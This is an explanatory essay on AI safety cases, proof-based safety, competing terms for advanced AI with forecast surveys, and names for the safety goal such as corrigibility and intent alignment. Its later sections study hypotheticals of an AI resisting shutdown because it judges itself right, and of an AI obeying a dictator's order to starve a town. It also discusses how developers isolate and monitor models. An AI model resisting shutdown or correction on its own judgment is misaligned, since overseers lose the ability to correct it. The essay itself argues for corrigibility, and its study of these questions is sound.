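A month later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

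In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and two reviews, one before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the model, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Each stage of a model's development and use needs its own safety argument. OpenAI says researchers can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so during research it relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. Once employees start using the model, it can reach the internet and the company's own code, and its alignment matters much more. Evidence that the isolation works would do little to show that the model is safe to use outside it.

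An internal advisory group can check OpenAI's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outside testers also examine the most capable models before release, but OpenAI still decides whether to release them, and it gains from doing so.

Preparing a safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. A British Nimrod surveillance aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and had treated the analysis as a formality.

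### Arguments that expire

Independent reviewers can look for this kind of complacency. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August argument. They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

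The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR has sometimes criticized an argument more than its conclusion. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. The claim could still be true, but if the argument for it is weak, readers have little reason to trust later conclusions that the company reaches in the same way.

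The argument that an AI is safe because its capabilities are limited can be sound for a while, but it no longer holds once the AI becomes capable of serious harm. Similarly, a lion cub may be too small to kill anyone today, but that is no reason to think it will be safe to keep for three years.

AI developers also struggle to measure how capable their models are. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. According to a blogger's analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's own best tests of this kind had also stopped distinguishing between strong models, and the company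 had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR still considered the catastrophic risk from these models low, but the margin was evidently hard to measure.

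A developer cannot defend a superintelligence as too weak to do serious harm, because by Richard Ngo's definition such a system outperforms all of humanity working together for a year. The developer would have to show either that the system has no tendency to cause a catastrophe or that people could contain it if it did. METR's agreement depended least on these two parts of Anthropic's argument.

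A good safety case therefore states when it stops applying. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, and that the same assessment held for future models within a specified scope (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Such a limit works only if someone checks whether each new model falls within it. METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than assessing each model once, at its public release. An assessment at release can come too late because staff may already have been using the model.

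### Proving it

A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tried. No amount of checking could show that the sum of any two even numbers is even, because there are infinitely many pairs, but a proof takes one line. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed using proofs to make AI safe. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes three components:

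- **A world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
- **A safety specification** is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the AI will meet the specification. Where the world model involves chance, the proof can instead put a limit on the probability of failure.

For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would be a set of equations for how a patient's blood sugar responds to food and insulin, with ranges to allow for differences between patients. The specification might be that blood sugar never falls to a dangerous level. The verifier would check a proof that no sequence of meals and doses within those ranges could make it fall that far.

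This approach avoids the problem of test awareness because the verifier checks a proof instead of observing the AI's behavior. The AI could even be opaque and untrusted. If it had to supply a valid proof with every plan, people would need to trust only the world model, the specification and the verifier, which can be a small, simple program.

The main objection is that the specification and the world model are the hardest parts to get right. A pump that never released any insulin would satisfy the pump's specification, even though the patient would die of high blood sugar. An engineer can fix this by adding an upper limit on blood sugar. But nobody has a complete list of the limits that an AGI would need, and "do not harm people" isn't a mathematical statement. The world model is at least as hard. If an AGI advised governments, the model would have to describe how voters, markets and armies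 respond to the AGI's advice.

A proof also provides no protection against anything its mathematical model of the system leaves out. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly. In 2018 other researchers showed that many modern processors can leak secrets through the timing of their operations, a kind of leak that the proof, though correct, did not cover.

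Omissions from the world model limit how strong a safety guarantee can be. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model leaves out something that would lead to disaster, the overall risk is at least about one in 1,000, even if the proof shows that disaster is impossible within the model.

Supporters reply that a world model can be useful without being complete. It can allow for every response within a wide range instead of predicting one. Engineers can start with narrow jobs, such as balancing an electricity grid, and have the system hand control to a simpler backup if events fall outside that range. AI systems can help write the models and specifications, and people can check them.

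This is a good answer for pumps and grids, where engineers have reliable equations, but it is much less convincing for a system that acts freely in society. The ranges would have to be so wide that almost no useful action could be proved safe, so the AGI could do very little.

Verification has advanced faster than the other parts of this approach since 2024. The seL4 project needed around twenty person-years to verify fewer than 10,000 lines of code, which made proofs of large programs seem impractical. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote computer-checked proofs for three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and by 2026 AI systems were writing such proofs for new research results. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach.

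Even when proofs take less work to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. In November 2026, OpenAI described four layers of protection: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. None of them is a proof about how a model will affect the world.

### Which kinds of safety the evidence can reach

Trials work well for testing whether an AGI is safe in the engineers' sense of tolerable risk, if the harm is common enough to count and mild enough to survive. For example, they could show that an AGI drafts contracts with an acceptable number of leaks. They can't show that it meets Russell's limit on extinction risk. They also can't show that people will keep control of it without an argument that connects small failures to large ones.

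A safety case can supply that argument, so it can address rare disasters and what Carlsmith calls loss of control. Its strength depends on the chance that its reasoning is wrong. If that chance is 1%, a calculated risk of one in a billion is not very reassuring, because the calculation assumes the reasoning is right. A fairly rough argument could meet Soares's lax threshold, a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, but it would still have to hold for an AGI powerful enough to perform his pivotal act, and the 2026 arguments were about much weaker systems.

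Of these methods, only proof could support a claim that a particular harm will never happen, and only if people can specify the harm and model the world in which it might occur. An AGI allowed to release only computer programs with proofs of correctness might come close to meeting those conditions. In Carlsmith's terms, its owners would be handling the problem of superintelligence without solving it, because they would be giving up most of what the AGI could do.

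## Other names for advanced AI, and whether they mean something different

A safety case has to name the system it covers. Many people who build or study advanced AI now avoid the term "AGI" and talk instead about powerful AI, transformative AI, recursive AI or self-sufficient AI. We can test whether a new name means something different by looking for a separating case, which is a possible system that clearly fits one name but not another.

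*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms and sorts them into four clusters. Terms in the first, such as AGI and superintelligence, describe what the AI would be like. Terms in the second, such as "whole-brain emulation", describe how people might build it. The third cluster, which includes transformative AI, concerns the effect on society, and the fourth concerns particular abilities that would be a turning point, such as doing AI research without help.

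Terms from different clusters are usually easy to tell apart. For instance, a faithful simulation of a mouse's brain would be a whole-brain emulation but nothing like an AGI. The distinctions are less clear within a cluster. The review lists about twenty wordings for AGI alone, and finds that people use "AGI", "strong AI" and "human-level AI" both inconsistently and interchangeably.

"Frontier model" can mean a model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, a model about as capable as the best existing ones, or a model with specific dangerous abilities. Under the second definition, a dangerous model stops being a frontier model once other models overtake it, even though it is as dangerous as before.

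### Ability: powerful AI and high-level machine intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defined "powerful AI" in an October 2024 essay. He considers "AGI" imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction and hype. He describes powerful AI as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming and mathematics. It has no body, but it can use a computer as a remote worker would, spend days or weeks on a task by itself, and operate robots or laboratory equipment. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

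A system that matched a well-educated adult in every mental ability would get full marks on the psychometric AGI score, but it wouldn't be powerful AI because it couldn't match a Nobel laureate. A model that outperformed the laureates in science but couldn't keep a musical beat would count as powerful AI but fall short of AGI, since rhythm is one of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test.

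Despite its modest name, powerful AI is closer to Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence than to its definition of AGI. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million years of work in one year. The experts DeepMind imagines would do 300,000 years of work in a decade. Total hours aren't all that matters, because some problems are hard to divide among many workers, but the copies would also be more talented than most of the experts.

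Amodei has also used a lower standard. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that at Davos in 2025 he predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Almost nobody has a Nobel prize, so a system could be better than almost everyone at biology and still not meet the standard for powerful AI.

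"High-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, comes from surveys. Bostrom helped coin it for a 2012 questionnaire, partly to avoid words that experts already associated with a particular camp. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition excludes tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

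The definition refers to "machines" in the plural, so a world with a separate specialised machine for every task would have reached HLMI even if none of the machines was an AGI. Conversely, an AGI that needed a billion dollars of computing a year to do one person's job wouldn't count towards HLMI, because the definition requires machines to be cheaper than human workers.

HLMI can also stand for *human*-level machine intelligence, which has at least two definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, defines it as machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses it for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. If machines beat the typical worker at 95% of all tasks but the best workers still beat the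 machines, only the 2019 definition would apply. If AI surpassed everyone at cognitive tasks but robots still couldn't fix a boiler, AI Futures Project's definition would apply, but Grace and colleagues' definition would not.

### One survey, two dates

These differences in wording can change a forecast by decades. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and received 1,714 answers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and received 774 answers.

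| Combined forecast | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

The 69-year gap is surprising because automating every task seems to include automating every occupation. A hairdresser's job consists of tasks such as cutting, washing, taking bookings and chatting. If machines could do each of these better and more cheaply, only combining them would be left, and that is arguably a task too. The question about tasks may even set the higher standard, because machines could take over an occupation before they could do every task within it. A dishwasher, for example, can take over the washing up without being able to scrub a plate by hand.

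*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also reports this gap, in a 2016 survey of 352 researchers. They estimated a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every task within about 45 years, and a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years.

The method of combining the answers doesn't explain the gap between tasks and occupations either. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, but *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) uses the raw answers. Among people asked directly how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 for tasks and 70 for occupations.

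Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, participants had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would take over last. Thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Participants may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have estimated when employers *would* automate every job instead of when they *could*.

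That last mistake is easy to make, even though both questions included the instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the occupations estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the question's wording rules this out. Language models drafted most of the report and human researchers checked it, yet the error remained. Since careful readers misread the question, busy respondents probably could too.

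The gap is good evidence that wording affects forecasts. Different people answered the two questions, so it is not evidence that researchers expect 69 years to pass between the two events. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers assigned the phrasings at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are an unlikely explanation. Asking the same people both questions side by side would be more revealing, since anyone who gave very different dates would have to explain why.

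The format of the question affected the forecasts even when the definition of HLMI stayed the same. Some participants gave the year by which HLMI would reach a certain probability, and others gave its probability by a certain year. Answers in the first format implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, compared with 34 years in the second.

What readers think experts believe therefore depends on which result gets reported. Adamczewski finds that the media and other writers have quoted the tasks forecast far more often than the occupations one. He combines the two, averages the answers differently, and gets even odds by 2073. That date is a reasonable forecast only if both questions describe the same event.

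All these dates are now mainly of historical interest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that even AI experts had expected slower progress than actually occurred.

Newer forecasts still depend on wording. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened. The main text defines AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote instead defines it as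 a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, and doesn't mention cost. A system that did better than 90% of professionals in each occupation, but worse than the best, could be AGI only under the main text's definition.

Differences in wording don't explain every disagreement about dates. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

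### Effect on the world: transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, introduced "transformative AI" in 2016. AISafety.info reports that he defined it as AI that changes the world at least as much as farming or industrialisation did. He wanted to describe the consequences of AI without assuming that it would have the same range of abilities as a person. The name does not refer to the transformer, the design behind most language models.

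A set of narrow programs that discovered cheap fusion power and cures for most diseases could be transformative without any of them being an AGI. An AGI would not be transformative if its makers kept it switched off in a laboratory. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, suggests that a "virtual professional", able to take over most remote work, could be transformative if employers were willing and legally able to use it.

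This definition suits people who study AI's possible effects on society, because it doesn't require them to settle what intelligence is. It is much less suitable for a law or contract. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that people may be able to tell that AI is transformative only after it has spread through the economy. Someone watching the first cotton mills open in the 1770s could not have known they were the start of an industrial revolution.

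The 2026 panel's answers suggest that experts also forecast transformative AI and AGI differently. Panellists rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, they gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10. They gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came, a 25% chance of it by 2039, which implies an overall chance of only about 20% by that year. The comparison is rough, because the 35% is an average and the 20% combines two medians. But it fits the view that AI could transform the world before most experts agreed to call it AGI.

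### Role in research: recursive AI and its relatives

Other terms refer specifically to AI that can do AI research, because such a system could speed up later AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" as AI that can "independently conduct the entire AI R&D lifecycle", producing markedly more advanced AI without human input. They give it a separate name because strategically important kinds of AI may arrive before or after AGI. Their other examples include "Pandemic AI", which can engineer and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can attack infrastructure such as power grids.

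Most well-educated adults could not run a frontier AI laboratory, so a system that only matched such an adult would be an AGI under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, but not a Recursive AI. A system that was superb at AI research but couldn't recognise a face or follow a film could be a Recursive AI without being an AGI.

Research also consists of several jobs, which AI may learn to do at different times. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as an AI so capable that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. An AI that programmed brilliantly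 but couldn't tell which experiments were worth running would qualify only as an Automated Coder.

Asking what a company would choose avoids having to list every skill a researcher needs. But companies can employ people and use AI together, so no company faces this choice, and someone has to guess what it would do. The standard also differs from the one for Recursive AI. An AI that could improve on itself without help, but took ten years to do what the best human team could do in one, would be a Recursive AI, though no company would give up that team for it.

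In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. For "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, their estimates of the chance of arrival before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

Karnofsky's PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", would automate science and technology in general, not only AI research. He argues that this could have explosive effects whether or not the AI was an AGI. A system that could improve AI but not run a chemistry laboratory would be a Recursive AI but not PASTA.

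### Independence from people: self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone called a self-sufficient AI population in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits. She defined it, without mentioning intelligence, as a set of AI systems and their physical infrastructure that "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died. The infrastructure includes the AIs' chips, the factories and power stations that support them, and the robots that build and maintain everything.

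Cotra was responding to an argument about whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was already an AGI. Dean Ball had said it basically was. Cotra disagreed, partly because it couldn't yet run a vending machine at a profit, but she didn't think the question was worth arguing about much. Like Helen Toner, she wanted people to name clearer milestones. Neither side would have claimed that Claude could mine quartz, make silicon wafers and repair the power grid by itself.

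Self-sufficiency depends on what people have built and handed over to AI, as well as on what AI can do, so a machine that outthought every expert would not be self-sufficient if people still ran its power stations. Cotra sees this dependence on adoption as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to, so anyone who rejects her forecast because they expect slow adoption disagrees with her about something important in the future.

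Her other reason is that AI systems would need to be self-sufficient to survive human extinction. If they killed everyone before then, they would soon stop running. But Cotra accepts that AI systems might take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work, and might trick or force some people into building what the systems needed. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place.

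It may also be unclear when this milestone has been reached. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and nobody knows whether the few people still involved are irreplaceable. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

### Which names are near-synonyms

Some terms are defined so similarly that only a contrived system could meet one definition and not the other. Hendrycks and colleagues use "Replacement AI" for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, "more effectively and affordably" than people. This is nearly the definition of HLMI. "Seed AI", an older term, means an AI that can program well enough to start a process of self-improvement that could lead to superintelligence.

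The table applies the separating-case test to these and other neighbouring terms. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

| Terms | Verdict | Separating case |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI and AGI | Near-synonyms | None that is clear, because both depend on which people and tasks one chooses |
| Replacement AI and HLMI | Near-synonyms | Machines that do all but a handful of tasks better and more cheaply |
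| Seed AI and Recursive AI | Near-synonyms | An AI that builds a few better generations and then can get no further |
| Self-sustaining AI and self-sufficient AI | Different | A rogue program that earns money online and rents servers from people |
| Searle's "strong AI" and AGI | Different | A machine that does every mental task but has no mind |

"Self-sustaining AI" is another term from Hendrycks and colleagues, for AI that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. A rogue program might do all of this but still need people to keep the electricity on, whereas self-sufficient AI could carry on without any people.

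Terms with nearly the same meaning are not always interchangeable. Researchers' forecasts for automating every task and automating every occupation differed by 69 years, though the two are about as close in meaning as Replacement AI and HLMI. Researchers might therefore give a very different date for Replacement AI than for HLMI.

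## Other names for the goal, and whether the goal is the same

"AGI" and "powerful AI" describe a machine, while other names describe what people want it to be: friendly, aligned, corrigible, personal or humanist. People often treat these as different names for the same good outcome. The separating-case test can also show whether they are.

### Good results, good motives and an off switch

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly AI" and defined it by results. In *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), he describes an AI whose actions are, "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity". The Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI*, a summary of his longer work on the subject, limits the term to systems that can already make real-world plans. Yudkowsky did not want such an AI to treat its current goals as "correct by definition", because its programmers might have made mistakes that it could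 help to fix.

Somebody still has to decide what benefits humanity. In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act on the wishes they would then share.

Stuart Russell's "beneficial AI" is a similar goal. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he calls machines beneficial to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve human objectives. Russell would build a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It would start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

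Researchers began replacing "Friendly AI" with "AI alignment" around 2015, according to GreaterWrong's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, but the new term had at least two meanings. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, first used "the alignment problem" to mean the problem of building AI that shares human values. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he switched to a narrower definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it "is trying to do" what the operator wants. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this "intent alignment".

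Intent alignment concerns an AI's motives, not its competence. An AI that buys you apples because it wrongly thinks you prefer them to oranges is still aligned. An aligned AI could even cause a disaster through ignorance, or build an unaligned successor by mistake. Locking a hostile AI in a secure box might prevent all harm, but it would not align the AI.

An AI can try to do what you want without sharing your values. An employee may work hard for a salary and leave when a competitor offers more, and an AI might cooperate on similar terms. An AI that shared your values completely might still act against your wishes, for example by hiding your car keys because it thought you were too tired to drive.

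The narrow definition leaves out some serious problems. A well-meaning AI could persuade people of a false moral theory, or change their lives faster than their judgement could adapt. Christiano treats such problems as separate and less urgent, and admits that his definition is "extremely imprecise".

A corrigible AI cooperates when its creators try to correct it or switch it off. Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues explained in *Corrigibility* (2015) why such an AI is hard to build. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. If its designers reward it for shutting down, it may provoke people into switching it off. The paper found no fully satisfactory way to build an AI that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. Even a corrigible AI might do its ordinary work badly, because corrigibility covers only how it responds to correction.

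### Names for particular projects

OpenAI's "superalignment" was intent alignment for much stronger systems. In July 2023 the company set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find out how to make "AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent". The company wrote about superintelligence instead of AGI to "stress a much higher capability level", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The goal was the same as for weaker systems but harder to reach, because people can check an assistant's work only while they understand it. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 after both leaders left, and Leike said he had "gradually lost trust" in the company's leadership, according to Fortune (2025).

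Sutskever later co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company's website lists "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" but doesn't define "safe". His explanations of the word have varied. According to GZERO Media, he told reporters in 2024 that he meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to the "trust and safety" work of content moderators. In a report excerpted by Slashdot, he said that, at minimum, the system should not harm humanity on a large scale, and that he would then like it to be "a force for good". In November 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the first real superintelligence should care for sentient life, care for people, be democratic, or "some combination thereof".

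Those aims can conflict. A democratic AI would allow factory farming if voters wanted it, while one that cared for all sentient life would try to end it. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs. If there were eight trillion sentient AIs and eight billion people, an AI that cared equally about each of them would give humanity about 0.1% of its concern. Sutskever conceded that sentient life might not be the best criterion.

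*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes building a "Scientist AI" instead of an agent. It would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Since other developers may build agents anyway, a Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail, for example by estimating how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm.

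In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published in July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg says the company aims to give everyone an AI that helps them achieve their own goals. He contrasts this aim with that of others in the industry who, by his account, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. He writes only briefly about safety, promising that Meta will be rigorous about the risks and careful about which models it makes freely available.

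Microsoft's term is "humanist superintelligence". *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes it as "a subordinate, controllable AI" that serves humanity, with real limits on how far it acts alone. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, expects it to consist mostly of systems for particular domains. His example is a medical system that solved 85% of a set of very hard diagnostic cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. By Bostrom's definition, a system that excels only at medicine is not a superintelligence, and neither is AlphaFold. Suleyman accepts the loss of breadth. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company will put human control ahead of maximum capability.

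### A cruel order, a blocked shutdown and a machine that only answers

In one hypothetical case, a dictator orders an AI to cut off food to a town that voted against him, and the AI obeys. In another, a city tries to switch off the AI that runs its flood defences, but the AI blocks the command because it correctly expects to save lives by staying on. In a third, an AI answers every question accurately but does nothing else.

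In the table, "yes" means that an AI that behaves this way could still deserve the name, and "open" means that the source doesn't settle the matter. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

| Name | Obeys the cruel order | Resists shutdown and is right | Only answers questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | No | Open | No |
| Beneficial AI | No | Open | Yes |
| Alignment with values | Open | Yes | Yes |
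| Alignment with intent | Yes | Open | Yes |
| Corrigibility | Yes | No | Yes |
| Superalignment | Open | Open | Yes |
| Safe superintelligence | Open | Open | Yes |
| Scientist AI | No | No | Yes |
| Personal superintelligence | Open | Open | Open |
| Humanist superintelligence | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a dictator orders an AI to starve a town, and the AI tries to do it. The AI meets Christiano's definition of intent alignment, the idea that partly replaced Friendly AI, because it is trying to do what its operator wants. It doesn't meet Yudkowsky's definition of Friendly AI, because starving the town benefits only the dictator. It doesn't meet Russell's definition either, since he thinks a machine should weigh the preferences of everyone it affects, not only its owner's.

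Several names don't settle the case of the dictator and the townspeople because they don't specify whose wishes count. Everyone involved is human, so "human intent" and "human values" could refer to either side's. Meta wants people to direct AI towards "what they value in their own lives", but its statement doesn't cover a person who values hurting others. How Sutskever's minimum applies depends on whether one town counts as "large scale".

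An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, which is different from sharing their values. Suppose an AI running a city's flood defences is ordered to shut down during a flood. If it shared the city's values and knew the order was a mistake, it would stay on, while a corrigible AI would shut down even if people drowned. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Russell and colleagues, tried to reconcile the two by making the machine uncertain about what people want, which gives it a reason to let them switch it off.

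Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of doing people 10 points of good and a 20% chance of doing them 30 points of harm. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30), and switching itself off is worth 0. But if people will stop the plan only when it is bad, letting them decide is worth 8 points on average (0.8 × 10). The machine then has a reason not to disable its off switch.

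That reason can disappear when the machine is confident and people make mistakes. If the machine is certain that the plan is worth 10 points, and expects people to wrongly stop the plan one time in four, letting them decide is worth only 7.5 points. Russell's machine might therefore resist in the case described here, so the table has "open" for beneficial AI.

The best argument for corrigibility is that the city's engineers don't know the AI is right. They would see the same refusal from an AI that was mistaken, or from one that had bad aims and a good excuse. Until someone can reliably tell these cases apart, an AI that always accepts shutdown seems the better choice, even though people will sometimes die as a result.

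It is unclear whether the AI's refusal to shut down counts as intent-aligned, because the city wants the AI off and also wants its residents alive. Christiano calls the phrase "what H wants", where H is the operator, even more problematic than "trying". Yudkowsky's definition, which is based on results, would permit the refusal. But according to the Alignment Forum summary, his design also had the AI pause its self-improvement when programmers asked for time to catch up.

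Nearly every name could describe an AI that only answers questions. Friendly AI is the exception, because the term applies to systems that make plans. It is unclear whether personal superintelligence fits, because Meta promises that it will help people "create what you want to see in the world", and accurate answers might not be enough for that.

Somebody could turn an AI that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next step towards a goal and carrying out that step. A simple program could do this thousands of times a day. Whether the system "never acts" therefore depends partly on what people connect it to, so a Scientist AI would need protection against this kind of use.

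### One outcome, opposite methods

The names are hard to compare partly because they describe different things. "Friendly AI" describes an outcome, "Scientist AI" a method for reaching one, and "personal superintelligence" whom the AI answers to. People who want the same outcome can still disagree about the method and about whom the AI should answer to.

Descriptions of the goal differ on whom the AI should serve. Christiano's definition names an operator, *Corrigibility* refers to the AI's creators, and Suleyman wants AI that works "for all of us". The difference matters even when nobody is cruel, because a company's engineers, its customers and the rest of humanity will sometimes give an AI different instructions. If a landlord and a tenant dispute a deposit, each one's personal superintelligence will argue for its owner, but an AI that serves "humanity" has no obvious side to take.

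Almost everyone who uses these names wants to avoid a catastrophe, but they disagree about how. Bengio's proposal removes the AI's goals, and Suleyman's limits its range and independence. Zuckerberg would spread the technology as widely as possible. In an August 2026 letter, he called for "balance of power as the foundation of safety", according to PPC Land. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he sees the biggest risk as one government or company having too much control.

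Sutskever, by contrast, thinks it would help to cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, though he isn't sure how. A cap would need an authority able to enforce it on every company and country, and that authority would hold the kind of concentrated power that Zuckerberg fears. Similarly, supporters of nuclear disarmament and of nuclear deterrence both want to prevent a nuclear war, but each side thinks the other's policy makes one more likely.

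Zuckerberg's argument works best for harms that other people can block or repair. If criminals use AI to write fraudulent emails, banks and their customers can use AI to detect them. It works much less well for harms that one person can impose on everyone. If one user in ten million wanted to start a pandemic, a billion users would include a hundred such people, and the good intentions of the rest would not stop a virus. Concentrated control reduces that danger but makes it easier for a government or company to use AI against everyone else, so people who share the goal of "no catastrophe" can still disagree about which risk to take.

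Sutskever predicts that companies' alignment strategies will converge as AI becomes visibly more powerful, and that the companies will find they are "striving towards the same thing". They may well converge on wanting an AI that doesn't destroy humanity, but they show less sign of agreeing on whom it should serve. Fortune (2026) reports that a year after his first statement, Zuckerberg was still contrasting Meta with laboratories that build AI for "companies, governments, or other institutions".

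Suleyman says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how to guarantee that a superintelligence stays contained and aligned. He also thinks less safe designs may develop faster than careful ones, which would reward companies for not converging.

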